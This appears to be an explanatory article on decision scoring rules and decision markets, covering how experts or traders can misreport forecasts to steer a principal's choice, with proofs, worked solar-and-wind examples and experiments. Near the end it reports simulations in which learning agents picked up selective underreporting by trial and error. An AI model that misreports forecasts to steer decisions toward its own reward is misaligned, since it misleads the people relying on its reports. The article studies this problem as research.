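# Decision scoring rules that pay experts according to the principal's own utility

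## Paying an adviser whose forecast decides what is done

A decision scoring rule is a formula for paying an expert whose advice determines which action someone else takes. The decision maker asks the expert what each option would lead to, takes the option that looks best based on the expert's report, and then pays the expert an amount that depends on the report and the result. The theory grew out of older work on how to pay weather forecasters, and computer scientists developed most of it between 2010 and 2020. Its main finding is that if the decision maker always takes the best-looking action, the only payments that give a single expert a reason to be honest are those that give the expert a stake in the decision maker's success. The same mathematics applies whether the expert is a consultant, an employee or a machine predictor trained by reward.

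### A firm choosing between two projects

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, imagine a company that must invest in either solar or wind energy. An expert believes the following about the two investments:

| | Profit | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Wind | 2/5 | 3/5 |

The company is the principal, the party who must choose and who wants a good result. (The literature conventionally calls the principal "she" and the expert "he".) The two investments are her actions, and profit and loss are the outcomes. Her utility function gives each outcome a number for how much she values it, say 1 for a profit and 0 for a loss. The expected utility of an action is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome. It is 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind, so she should build solar.

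With more than two outcomes, the best action may not be the safest one. If a large profit is worth 10, a small profit 2 and a loss −5, a project with an even chance of the large profit or the loss has an expected utility of 2.5, which beats a project that is certain to make the small profit. The same model fits a principal who also cares which project she runs, apart from how it turns out. Chen and Kash (2011) note in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* that each action can be given its own separate set of outcomes.

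The principal has no table of her own and cannot inspect the expert's. She can only promise a payment that makes the true table the most profitable one for him to report.

### Scoring a forecast that changes nothing

Suppose the company has already signed the solar contracts and only wants to know how likely a profit is. This classical problem has a complete solution.

A scoring rule determines an expert's payment from the probability distribution he reports and the outcome that then occurs. The rule is proper if he expects no other report to pay more than his true belief. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) defines it as strictly proper if he expects every other report to pay less. A flat fee of $5 is proper, as Chen and colleagues point out, but it is not strictly proper, because the expert earns the same whether he reports his true belief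 or makes the numbers up.

An obvious first attempt at something better is to pay the expert the probability he gave to whatever happened. It fails. An expert who believes in a 2/3 chance of profit, and says so, expects 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9. If he announces that profit is certain he expects 2/3, so the rule rewards exaggeration. The quadratic score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, corrects this by charging for confidence:

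payment = 2p(ω) − Σp²

Here p(ω) is the probability the expert reported for the outcome ω that actually occurred, and Σp² is the sum of the squares of all the probabilities he reported. For an expert who believes that the chance of profit is 2/3, four possible reports compare as follows:

| Reported chance of profit | Payment after a profit | Payment after a loss | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
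| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2/3 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| 9/10 | 0.98 | −0.62 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.33 |

The honest report comes out on top, and a line of algebra shows that it always does. Write p for the probabilities the expert believes and q for those he reports. His expected payment is 2Σpq − Σq², and completing the square turns this into

Σp² − Σ(p − q)²

The second term is the squared distance between belief and report. A misreport lowers the expert's expected payment by exactly this amount, and only an honest report avoids the loss. The remaining term, Σp², is the payment an honest expert expects. This honest score is the most important quantity in what follows.

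The honest score depends on how uncertain the event is. For two outcomes it is 0.5 when they are equally likely, 0.56 at odds of two to one, 0.82 at nine to one, and 1 when the expert is sure. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) separates two influences on a forecaster's pay by writing the rule as a squared error, which is the same rule on a different scale. If the true chance of an event is p and the forecast is f, the expected squared error is (p − f)² + p(1 − p). The first term comes from the forecaster's bias, which he controls. The second is the variance of the event, which he cannot affect in the classical problem.

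Other strictly proper rules also have honest scores that vary with the event. For any fixed report, the expected payment is a weighted average of the possible payments, so it is a straight-line function of what the expert believes. Under a proper rule the honest score at each belief is the highest of all these lines, and the upper edge of a family of straight lines is a convex curve, one that bends upwards. A theorem that Chen and Kash trace to the computer scientist John McCarthy and the statistician Leonard Savage makes the connection exact. Leaving aside some technicalities about infinite payments, a scoring rule is proper if and only if it has the form

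S(p, ω) = G(p) − G′(p)·p + G′(p)_ω

where G is a convex function, G′(p) is its slope at p (a subgradient, where G has a kink), and G′(p)_ω is the component of that slope for the outcome ω. G is then the honest score. Putting G(p) = Σp² into the formula gives back the quadratic rule.

Strict properness requires a strictly convex G, so whenever a forecast is uncertain, at least one of the possible outcomes would give an honest expert a higher expected score if it were certain. For example, the logarithmic rule pays log p(ω), so an honest expert expects 0 when the outcome is certain and −log m when m outcomes are equally likely.

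None of this does any harm as long as no one can influence the event. A forecaster in a city with changeable weather earns less than an equally honest colleague in a desert, but neither can change that by distorting a forecast. McCarthy stated this condition in 1956, and Boeken and colleagues quote his assumption that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event".

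The condition allows the principal to act on the forecast by, for example, carrying an umbrella or cancelling a picnic, because neither changes the chance of rain. McCarthy's own problem was of this type. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled imagining a principal whose payoff depends on her action and on the weather, and a weatherman who can run experiments at his own cost. He wanted a payment that would lead the weatherman to run the experiments she would choose if she bore the costs herself. He wrote that the solution amounted to "selling the weatherman our business", together with a fair side bet on the weather. He also mentioned that Gleason had found an error in the case of just two kinds of weather, which he never followed up. The idea of giving a forecaster a stake in the principal's payoff is therefore as old as the theory, but in 1956 its purpose was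 to pay for the forecaster's effort, and the principal's action could not affect the weather.

### When the forecast picks the action

If the contracts are still unsigned, the expert fills in the table's rows for both solar and wind, and the company builds whichever project has the higher expected utility according to his figures. A rule that turns the report into an action is a decision rule, and this one can be called the best-action rule. McCarthy's condition no longer holds, because the forecast affects whether the company makes a profit, though only through its choice of project. Researchers use the term "performative prediction" for a forecast that changes the odds of what it predicts, and advice to a decision maker is a special case.

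The principal therefore sees the result of only one project. If she builds solar, nobody will know what the wind farm would have earned. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that a firm can tie an adviser's pay to his predictions and to what happens after the decision, but not to what would have happened after a different one. If the company builds solar, a false figure in the solar row can cost the expert money, but a false figure in the wind row costs him nothing.

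The other consequence concerns which row the expert will answer for. Suppose the company pays him the quadratic score on the row of the project it builds. If P is his true belief about that project and Q is what he reported about it, the earlier algebra still applies, and he expects

ΣP² − Σ(P − Q)²

In the classical problem, the adviser's report could not affect the first term. Here the term depends on which project is built, and his report determines that choice. His best plan is therefore to work out which project has the more predictable result, report honestly on that one, and say whatever is needed about the other to get the more predictable one built.

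In a variant of the example from Chen and colleagues, the expert still believes that wind has a 2/5 chance of profit, but gives solar only a 1/3 chance. The company should now build wind. If the expert reports his beliefs honestly, his expected payment is (2/5)² + (3/5)² = 0.52. If he instead reports that wind has no chance, the company builds solar and his expected payment rises to (1/3)² + (2/3)² ≈ 0.56, while the company's chance of a profit falls from 40 per cent to 33. Checking his record will not expose the lie, because the company can test only his solar forecast, which he reported honestly.

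In the first table the same payment did no damage, because solar was both the better project and the more predictable one. With two outcomes worth 1 and 0, the expert earns most from the project whose chance of profit is furthest from one half. His interest conflicts with the company's exactly when the two chances of profit add up to less than one. The problem therefore arises when the prospects are poor, because the most predictable result is then that the worse project fails.

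Boeken and colleagues describe the same manoeuvre in traffic forecasting. If traffic on Route A is hard to predict, a forecaster can announce a terrible jam there. Drivers then switch to Route B, where traffic is easier to predict. He gets a good score for forecasting Route B accurately, and nothing contradicts what he said about Route A.

How far the two interests can diverge is clearest in an example from Oesterheld and Conitzer. There are m possible outcomes. The best action leads to each of them with probability 1/m, and another action leads with certainty to a bad one. An honest forecast for the best action earns an expected

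2/m − m × (1/m)² = 1/m

while an honest forecast for the bad action earns 2 − 1 = 1. With ten outcomes, the expert expects ten times as much from recommending the action that is sure to turn out badly. The principal's utility function appears nowhere in this calculation, so the expert's preference stays the same however much the bad outcome would cost her. Doubling or halving his fee leaves it unchanged too. Any strictly proper score for accuracy invites some version of this manoeuvre, since its honest score cannot be flat, and an impossibility theorem of 2010 put the difficulty in general form.

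### What the theory takes for granted

Chen and Kash assume that the expert is risk neutral, meaning he judges a payment scheme by the average payment he expects. This is only a minor restriction in the classical theory, because a principal who knows how the expert values money can usually convert each score into the sum that is worth that much to him.

A stronger assumption is that the expert cares only about the payment and has no other stake in the decision. Boutilier (2012), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, calls this "patently false" in many settings. A division head may overstate demand for a new product because her division would receive a research budget. A member of a hiring committee may deliberately misstate how likely a candidate is to accept a rival offer, to help a favourite. Boutilier's remedy is to subtract from the expert's pay whatever the expert gains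 from the decision that the forecast brings about, and to add an ordinary proper score. To do this exactly, the principal must know what the expert would gain from each decision. If the principal has only partial knowledge, Boutilier can only bound the harm from misreporting.

The remedy also relies on McCarthy's condition, because demand for the product in Boutilier's example is the same whatever the company decides. In the solar and wind example, the expert has no interest in either project until the payment for accuracy gives him one, so screening advisers for conflicts of interest would not have helped.

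The expert also knows in advance how the principal will choose and how she will pay. He already has his beliefs, so the theory leaves out the cost of research, which McCarthy had taken into account in 1956. He can influence the outcome only through what he tells the principal, as in the model of Chen and colleagues.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's remaining assumption is that once the report is in, the principal takes the action with the highest expected utility according to it. She could instead promise to build wind occasionally even when the forecast favours solar, so that every row of the table has some chance of being tested. But keeping that promise would mean choosing a project that, given the report, she expects to be worse. They assume that she cannot or will not commit to this, so the payment formula is the only thing she can design.

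## 2010: accuracy scores fail and a stake in success repairs them

### Hanson's called-off bets

In 1996, more than a decade before anyone worked out how to pay a single adviser, the economist Robin Hanson proposed taking advice from a betting market. His example in *Policy Markets* is whether re-electing President Clinton would make a war more likely. People bet on whether there will be a war, and the organiser refunds all bets if Clinton loses. A contract that pays $1 if there is a war is worth 30 cents to someone who thinks the chance of war is 30 per cent if Clinton wins, so the market price is an estimate of that chance. In a second market, the bets stand only if Clinton loses, and voters can compare the two prices.

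Hanson turned this into a general method in his 1999 article "Decision Markets". His talk of the same title (Hanson 1999) pairs choices with outcomes that traders could forecast: a company's chief executive with its share price, gun control with crime, and school vouchers with test scores. In *My Best Idea* (2026), Hanson describes the method as combining two older ideas, that speculative markets gather scattered information well and that information is most valuable when it bears on a particular decision.

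The company choosing between solar and wind would open one market for each project. Suppose a trader pays 60 cents for a contract that pays $1 if solar makes a profit. If the company builds solar, he ends up with $1 or nothing. If it builds wind, he gets his 60 cents back. He can win or lose only if the company builds solar, so he only needs to consider how likely a profit is in that case.

Hanson also found a way to avoid the refunds. One kind of claim pays $1 if the company builds solar and makes a profit, another pays $1 if it builds solar whether or not it profits, and traders exchange one kind for the other. If a solar-and-profit claim trades for 0.6 of a plain solar claim, that price implies a 60 per cent chance that solar would make a profit. If the company builds wind, both kinds of claim are worthless, so no trades need to be refunded.

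Hanson's 1999 slides already list one difficulty, "decision-time uncertainty", meaning that the decision maker may learn something after the prices have formed. *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* gives an example from a debate with critics. An ordinary coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. A trick coin has a 59 per cent chance of being the kind that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. A day before the markets close, the organiser reveals which kind it is, and then flips whichever coin has the higher price. Before the announcement, traders will pay far more than 59 cents for heads on the trick coin, because the organiser will flip it only if it turns out to be the kind that always lands heads. Hanson proposes letting people with inside information trade, and announcing the timing of a decision just before making it.

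The traders in this example are honest. Their price is a correct estimate of the chance of heads given that the organiser picks the trick coin, which is different from the chance that the coin would land heads if someone flipped it today. Whether the payments give traders a reason to be honest is a separate problem. Chen and colleagues note that Hanson did not analyse it when he proposed decision markets.

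### Why no payment can test the whole table

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, did that analysis in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). They began with the setting of the solar and wind example, which has a single expert and two outcomes, success and failure.

A decision rule is deterministic if the same report always leads to the same action. Their Theorem 1 shows that no deterministic rule has a strictly proper score, which means no payment makes the expert strictly prefer to tell the truth about every row of the table.

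A counting argument shows why. Suppose that each of the two projects can only have a 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4 chance of profit, which allows nine tables. For each table the company builds one project, and it can check only the figure for that project, such as "solar, 1/2". There are six such combinations of project and figure, so at least two of the nine tables must share one. For those two tables, the company builds the same project with the same reported chance of profit, and the tables differ only in the row that it will never test.

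Call these tables A and B. Reporting A earns the expert some expected amount x, and reporting B earns him y. Neither amount depends on which table he believes, because both give the same chance of profit for the project that the company builds. Strict honesty requires x to be greater than y if he believes A and less than y if he believes B, and no payment can satisfy both requirements.

If the principal requires only that lying never increase the expert's expected pay, x and y must each be at least as great as the other, so they must be equal. An honest expert's expected pay therefore cannot depend on what he reports about the actions not taken, as long as the choice stays the same. Othman and Sandholm call a condition of this kind independence of irrelevant alternatives, a term from voting theory.

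They therefore settled for a weaker goal, quasi-strict properness, which requires that the expert have a strict incentive to be honest about the action the principal takes and no incentive to lie about the others. This gives up little of practical value, because a company that builds the better project and knows its true prospects does not need an exact figure for the one it rejected.

Chen and Kash point out that the 2010 definition fails when two actions are equally good. Suppose that both have a 0.5 chance of success and the expert reports 0.4 for one of them. The principal takes the other action, which the expert reported honestly, so the expert's expected pay is the same as if he had been honest about both. The original definition counts this as a violation. Chen and Kash made a small correction, requiring strict honesty only about the action the report leads the principal to take.

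### The honest score must rise with the chance of success

Ordinary accuracy scores miss even this weaker goal. In Othman and Sandholm's Example 1, the expert believes that one action has a 0.5 chance of success and another a 0.25 chance. The principal follows the best-action rule and pays the logarithmic score in base 10, with one unit added to keep the typical payment positive. If the expert reports both figures honestly, he expects

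1 + log 0.5 ≈ 0.70

If he reports 0.25 honestly but claims that the better action has only a 0.2 chance, the principal takes the worse one and he expects

1 + 0.25 × log 0.25 + 0.75 × log 0.75 ≈ 0.756

He gains about 8 per cent, and the principal's chance of success falls by half.

Theorem 5 requires the honest score to rise with the probability of success, which it does not do under this payment. If the score is higher at 0.25 than at 0.5, as it is here, an expert who believes that two actions have those chances of success can always collect the higher amount by understating the better action's chance so that the worse one is chosen. A rising honest score removes this incentive. If the expert gets a worse action chosen, he can expect at most the honest score for that action, which is lower than the honest score for the best one. If he gets the best action chosen, an ordinary proper score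 already makes him report its chance correctly.

No symmetric scoring rule has an honest score that always rises with the probability of success (Theorem 6). A rule is symmetric if it treats the two outcomes alike, so that a forecast of 0.9 followed by success pays the same as a forecast of 0.1 followed by failure. The honest score is therefore the same at 0.1 as at 0.9, so it cannot rise throughout the range between them. The logarithmic and quadratic scores are both symmetric. An asymmetric rule can place the lowest honest score somewhere other than one half, such as at the usual frequency of rain, but the score still falls as the probability rises toward that point. According to Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017), in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, Othman and Sandholm found that none of the asymmetric rules in the existing literature worked either.

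They then described all the smooth payments that do work. Write f(p) for the payment after a success and g(p) for the payment after a failure, where p is the reported chance for the action taken. An expert who believes p and reports q expects

p f(q) + (1 − p) g(q)

For honesty to be his best choice, the slope of this expression must be zero at q = p. This gives p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p) = 0, or

f′(p) / g′(p) = (p − 1) / p

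The ratio is negative, so a more optimistic report has to raise the payment after a success and lower it after a failure. Any smooth accuracy score meets this condition.

The other condition comes from the slope of the honest score, p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p). Differentiating gives f(p) − g(p) plus the expression that has just been set to zero. The honest score therefore rises exactly where

f(p) > g(p)

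The expert must earn more if the project succeeds than if it fails, whatever he predicted. Even an expert who gave the project a 10 per cent chance of success must earn more if it succeeds. The quadratic score instead pays more for failure whenever the reported chance of success is below one half.

### The quadratic score plus a success bonus

Othman and Sandholm constructed a payment that meets both conditions:

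f(p) = 1 − (1 − p)², g(p) = −p²

The slopes are 2(1 − p) and −2p, which have the required ratio, and f exceeds g by 2p. An honest expert expects

p(2p − p²) − (1 − p)p² = p²

which rises all the way from 0 to 1. In the earlier example, with chances of 2/5 for wind and 1/3 for solar, he now expects 0.16 from an honest report and only 0.11 from steering the company to solar.

A little algebra on their formulas shows where the improvement comes from. Put the quadratic score in the form "one minus the squared error", which is the rule of the previous section on half the scale with a constant added. It pays 1 − (1 − p)² after a success and 1 − p² after a failure. Adding one unit whenever the project succeeds, and then subtracting one unit in every case, gives exactly Othman and Sandholm's rule. The two payments are the same after a success, and theirs is one unit lower after a failure:

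| Reported chance | Success, either rule | Failure, accuracy score | Failure, Othman and Sandholm | Honest score, accuracy score | Honest score, Othman and Sandholm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.99 | −0.01 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.94 | −0.06 | 0.81 | 0.06 |
| 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.84 | −0.16 | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.19 | −0.81 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

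The rule works because it pays a bonus for success. The constant doesn't affect incentives, only how much the principal pays on average, so she could add it back if the expert refused to risk owing her money.

How large must the bonus be? With a bonus of c, the honest score is

p² − p + 1 + cp

and its slope is 2p − 1 + c. When p is close to zero the slope is close to c − 1, so the score rises over the whole range only if c is at least 1. Othman and Sandholm's rule uses the smallest bonus that is safe for every possible belief.

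A smaller bonus still does some good. If the better action has chance b and the worse one chance a, honesty earns the expert more than steering by

(b − a)(a + b − 1 + c)

Without a bonus, the expert gains from steering when the two projects' chances of success add up to less than one, as shown in the previous section. With a bonus of 0.5, he gains only when they add up to less than 0.5. A company that knows its projects are reasonably promising could therefore offer a bonus of less than one, but if both projects turn out to be very unlikely to succeed, the expert will again prefer the worse one.

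The bonus must be large enough relative to the reward for accuracy, so if the company doubles the quadratic part to encourage more careful forecasts, it must double the bonus too. For some accuracy scores, such as the base-10 logarithmic score, no finite bonus removes the problem completely. With a bonus of c, the honest score under this rule rises with the chance of success only when that chance exceeds 1/(1 + 10^c). A bonus of one unit therefore leaves the expert with the wrong incentive when every project has less than about a 9 per cent chance of success.

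If a success is worth 1 to the principal and a failure 0, a bonus paid on success gives the expert a share in the principal's project, in addition to an accuracy score. Combining the two is possible here partly because there are only two outcomes. As Oesterheld and Conitzer note, the expected utility of a yes-or-no result determines its whole distribution, so an expert who reveals either one also reveals the other. Their 2020 theorem settles the case of more than two outcomes.

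The repair also works only if the principal follows the best-action rule. Suppose the company prefers solar for reasons unrelated to profit, and will build wind only if wind's reported chance of profit is at least ten points higher. The expert believes that solar has a 0.50 chance and wind 0.55. If he reports honestly, the company builds solar and he expects a payment of 0.25. If he instead reports 0.40 for solar, the company builds wind and he expects about 0.30. Because his payment depends on the company's profit, he will lie to override any preference that the payment leaves out.

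### Why the repair fails in a market

A decision market replaces the single expert with many traders. In the version that Othman and Sandholm studied, the traders revise a public forecast one after another, and the organiser pays each of them the score of the new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced. Hanson had devised this arrangement, a market scoring rule, for ordinary prediction markets. A trader who changes nothing earns nothing, and a trader who improves the forecast earns the amount of the improvement. With the quadratic score in its squared-error form, a trader who believes p and moves the forecast from r to q expects

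(p − r)² − (p − q)²

In an ordinary prediction market, this is highest at q = p. In a decision market, the organiser pays it only for the action taken and voids the markets for the other actions.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simple example. The market currently gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind 2/5. The last trader to act agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If he corrects only solar's forecast, the company builds wind, and he earns nothing because he did not change wind's forecast. If he also reports that wind has no chance, the company builds solar and pays him for correcting solar's forecast. He expects to gain 2/9, on the scale that Chen and colleagues use, by getting the company to build the project he believes is worse.

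The bonus for success does not help in a market where the organiser pays the difference between two scores. Both scores contain the same bonus if the project succeeds, so it cancels. Othman and Sandholm's repaired rule and the plain quadratic score therefore pay exactly the same amounts, and a trader paid for moving a price has no remaining stake in whether the project succeeds.

Theorem 8 generalizes the failure by showing that no market scoring rule can keep every trader honest under the best-action rule, even if each considers only his current trade. In Example 2, restated for the two projects, a trader believes that solar has a 0.8 chance of success and wind 0.75. The market prices solar correctly at 0.8 but wind at only 0.2. If he raises wind to 0.75, the company builds solar and he earns nothing for a large, accurate correction. If he instead raises wind to just above 0.8, the company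 builds wind and he expects to profit, because the new price is still much closer to his belief than 0.2 was. Othman and Sandholm put his expected gain at about 0.15, but the amount depends on the scoring rule and its scale. The squared-error formula above gives 0.55² − 0.05² = 0.30.

Similar cases exist for any continuous accuracy score. If the trader's belief about wind is only slightly below the correct price of solar, overstating wind by that amount barely lowers his accuracy score, while the payment for correcting a badly mistaken wind price can be substantial. The damage to the company can be larger than in Example 2, where its chance of success drops from 0.80 to 0.75. Under the squared-error formula, overpricing wind is profitable whenever wind's market price was further below the trader's belief than solar's chance of success is above it. If the market had priced wind at zero, a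 trader could profit from making the company choose a project with a 0.45 chance of success over one with a 0.80 chance.

Ordinary markets stay accurate because traders profit from other people's mistakes, but here the next trader gains nothing by correcting the false price. If someone lowers wind from just above 0.8 to its true 0.75, the company goes back to solar and the organiser voids the wind market, so the correction earns nothing. Solar's price was already right, so there is nothing to earn there either.

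Overpricing the worse project can survive even when better-informed people have time to respond. Underpricing the better project is less secure. If a trader in the previous example claims that wind has no chance, a later trader can raise it back to 2/5, and the company then builds wind and pays for the correction. Underpricing is therefore safe only for someone who moves last, which is why Chen and colleagues assume that their trader does.

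*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) extends the impossibility result to every decision rule that gives some action no chance of being taken, leaving only rules that choose partly at random. The 2010 result remains the standard objection to letting markets make decisions. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), a research agenda, cites it as showing that a "neutral fully-informed trader may gain personally" by causing a worse outcome.

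### Do people and learning agents exploit it?

Teschner and colleagues tested the manipulation with paid participants recruited online, all of whom had passed a test on the rules. Each saw two urns of 100 balls and knew whether an urn held 32 or 68 black ones. The participants traded in two markets on the chance of drawing a black ball, and an automated principal used the prices to pick an urn. The experimenters showed them the expected payout in each market. On average, manipulation earned about five times as much as honesty.

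In the first experiment, 398 people traded alone. When manipulation was profitable and the principal followed the best-action rule, the combined pricing error in the two markets was about 6 points higher than the roughly 33 points seen when she drew from both urns. Over all rounds, prices pointed to the wrong urn 21.8 per cent of the time under the best-action rule, compared with 17.4 per cent when both draws counted. Prices were just as distorted when the principal chose partly at random. The effect was real but small, given how clearly the screen showed which trades were profitable.

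The second experiment paired 186 people so that each had a rival in the same markets, and the effect was no longer detectable. The data are too imprecise to establish Teschner and colleagues' conclusion that a second trader eliminates manipulation. The estimated change in the pricing error was −0.6 points with a standard error of 5, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as the lone traders'. The participants also had only about two minutes a round and earned about $2.40 for the whole session. Professional traders with large sums at stake would have more time and more reason to work out the better strategy.

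Machine learners can discover selective underreporting by trial and error. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) describes simulations in which agents learn to forecast from the scores they receive. (In a contextual bandit problem, the learner sees some background information, chooses an option, and observes only that option's result.) When a single agent faced a principal who always took the action that looked best, whether the agent learned to report accurately or to underreport selectively depended on its initial parameters. The accurate and underreporting agents differed in only two of their weights.

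## 2011 to 2014: choosing at random or asking only for a recommendation

An expert can profit from manipulating a decision market because the company never tests the forecast for the project it turns down. Chen and Kash began looking for ways round this in 2011, Chen and colleagues extended the work the same year, and Chen and colleagues combined the results in a 2014 article. In that article, the principal can sometimes take an action that the forecasts do not favour, so that the forecast for every action has some chance of being tested. Or she can ask only which action to take, instead of asking for a forecast for each one.

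### Giving every project a chance

Suppose the company promises to build the better-looking project with 95 per cent probability and the other with 5 per cent probability. This decision rule has full support, meaning that every action has some chance of being chosen whatever the experts report.

The company must also change the payment, because an expert would otherwise care mainly about the project with the 95 per cent chance of being built. Chen and colleagues take a strictly proper score for the project that the company builds and divide it by the probability of choosing that project. The company therefore multiplies the score by 20 if it builds the project with the 5 per cent chance, and by about 1.05 if it builds the other.

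Write R(a) for the probability of action a, and s(a) for the score the expert expects on his forecast for a if the company takes it. His expected payment is

Σ R(a) × s(a)/R(a) = Σ s(a)

where both sums run over all the actions. The probabilities cancel, so he expects as much as if the company built both projects and paid him an ordinary score on each. His report still influences which project the company builds, but this no longer affects his expected pay.

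Take again the last trader in the solar and wind market, who would correct solar's chance of profit from 2/3 to 1/3 and agrees with the market's 2/5 for wind. In the market with refunds, he gained 2/9 by claiming that wind had no chance. Under the 95 and 5 per cent rule, honesty and that lie compare as follows:

| Report on wind | Chance of building solar | Expected pay, solar forecast | Expected pay, wind forecast | Total |
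|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/5 (honest) | 5% | 0.05 × 20 × 2/9 = 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 0 (the lie) | 95% | 2/9 = 0.22 | 0.05 × 20 × (−0.32) = −0.32 | −0.10 |

An honest trader now expects the full 2/9 for correcting the solar price, even though the company will probably build wind. The lie about wind, which used to cost him nothing, now costs him 0.32.

Chen and colleagues compare the principal to an overworked teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If the assistant is more likely to mark some questions than others, students will neglect the less likely ones. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being marked and dividing the mark by that probability, so that a student's expected grade is the same as if the whole exam had been marked.

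Random choice can make a market worse if the payments are not weighted correctly. Chen and Kash give an example in which the principal picks each of two actions with a probability proportional to its reported chance of success, and the payment is strictly proper for a single expert. Suppose a market uses this payment, the prices are 0.8 and 0.7, and the next trader agrees with both. He does best by moving them both to 0.75. His expected gain is only 0.005, but the principal can no longer tell from the prices which action is better, and a later trader who shares his beliefs has no reason to move them back. The trader gains because he pays the score of the forecast he replaces, and he can lower that expected cost by changing the odds that each action is chosen. Dividing the score by the probability of the chosen action prevents this, because the expected cost is then fixed in advance.

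### Why the principal cannot avoid the randomness

The 2014 article defines a strictly proper pair as a decision rule and a payment that meet two conditions. The expert's expected payment for a forecast must not depend on the probabilities with which the principal finally chooses, and it must be highest only when he reports his true beliefs. The first condition matters in a market because later traders can change the final forecast, and with it each project's chance of being chosen.

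Theorem 4.1 shows that every strictly proper pair has a decision rule with full support. The reasoning is the same as for Othman and Sandholm's 2010 result. If some final forecast leads the company to rule out wind completely, two experts who disagree only about wind have the same best report.

Theorem 4.2 describes all the payments that work. Let P be the whole table that the expert reports and G a strictly convex function of such tables. The payment when the principal takes action a and sees outcome ω must have the form

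S = G(P) − G′(P):P + G′(P)(a, ω)/R(a)

The colon means multiplying the two tables entry by entry and adding up the results. Apart from the division by R(a), this is the McCarthy and Savage formula for ordinary scoring rules, with a table in place of a single forecast. Averaging over actions and outcomes cancels R(a), and an expert who believes Q expects

G(P) + G′(P):(Q − P)

This is the height at Q of the flat surface that touches G at P. A strictly convex function lies above such a surface everywhere except at the point of contact, so the expert gets the maximum, G(Q), only by reporting P = Q. The theorem also includes the converse, that every strictly proper pair has this form, so no strictly proper payment can avoid the division by R(a).

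With a single expert, a strictly proper payment can exist even if some reports lead the principal to rule out an action, because the expert's own report sets the probabilities of the actions. But any such report has others arbitrarily close to it that give every action a positive probability, and Chen and colleagues doubt that this exception is useful in practice.

### What random choice costs

The drawback is that the principal sometimes takes an action she has good reason to think is worse. In the example this hardly matters, because building solar 5 per cent of the time lowers the company's chance of profit only from 40 per cent to about 39.7. It would matter a great deal if the rejected project could bankrupt the company.

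She can reduce this risk by making the bad action rarer, but the payments then grow. Suppose the trader honestly corrects solar's price and the company builds solar with a probability of 5 per cent. If it builds solar, he gains 13.3 after a loss and pays 13.3 after a profit; otherwise he receives nothing. Without weighting, the amounts would be 2/3. If the company reduces solar's probability to 1 per cent, the amount at stake rises to 66.7. Chen and colleagues show that the principal's worst-case loss has no upper limit if the probability of some action can come arbitrarily close to zero.

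Her budget therefore determines how rarely she can take a bad action. They calculate the smallest affordable probability for each action by dividing the largest unweighted payment it could require by the budget. If the market opened with solar at 2/3 and closed at 1/3, a company with a budget of 10 would have to give solar a chance of at least 6.7 per cent. It can give the remaining probability to the project that looks best. If the minimum probabilities add up to more than one, the budget is too small for any rule.

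The experts also have reason to doubt the principal's promise to choose at random, because once the forecasts are in, she would benefit from ignoring an unlucky draw and taking the best action. Chen and colleagues imagine a project manager who must be willing to hire the slower of two developers to run the market, and call this "simply not credible behavior". The experts do not need to know the exact probabilities, which the principal can even set after seeing the final forecast, but they must believe that every action has a real chance of being chosen. If they suspect that she will ignore the draw, a twentyfold payment on the project they expect her to reject is worth nothing to them, and they are in effect paid only for the project they think she will choose.

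The method is most practical where an unwanted choice does little harm. Repeating an unwanted study wastes only some research money, whereas a company that builds the wrong power plant cannot easily undo the decision. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) used the method to choose which of 41 published social science experiments to repeat. They told 162 traders that the 12 studies with the highest prices would be repeated, along with the 12 with the lowest and 2 drawn at random from the remaining 17. Each of those 17 had a 2 in 17 chance, so the inverse-probability rule multiplied the payoffs on the two chosen by 8.5. Ten of the 12 highest-priced studies replicated, compared with 4 of the 12 lowest-priced. The prices were informative, but there was no comparison market without the random draw, so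 the results cannot show how much the better incentives contributed.

### Contracts instead of scores

Most traders are used to buying and selling contracts, and few would want to report a table of probabilities and wait for a score. Chen and colleagues had warned in 2011 that contracts for their markets would need variable payouts or large upfront costs. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, accept the variable payouts. A contract on a solar profit pays out only if the company builds solar and makes a profit, and the amount is $1 divided by the probability with which the company chose solar. If that probability was 5 per cent, the contract pays $20. Someone who believes that solar has a 1/3 chance of profit values it at

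0.05 × 1/3 × $20 ≈ $0.33

so the price can still be read as a probability. There are no refunds, unlike in Hanson's market, and a buyer usually loses his whole stake when the company builds wind.

Wang and Pfeiffer prove that traders expect the same profit as in the scoring version, provided that the payout is exactly one divided by the probability that the option is chosen. But a trader who only buys contracts can never lose more than he paid, however small that probability, while the organiser can no longer know in advance how much she might owe. For example, a trader could buy a profit contract and a loss contract on solar together for $1. This leaves the prices unchanged and gives him a 5 per cent chance of receiving $20, and he can buy as many of these pairs as he likes.

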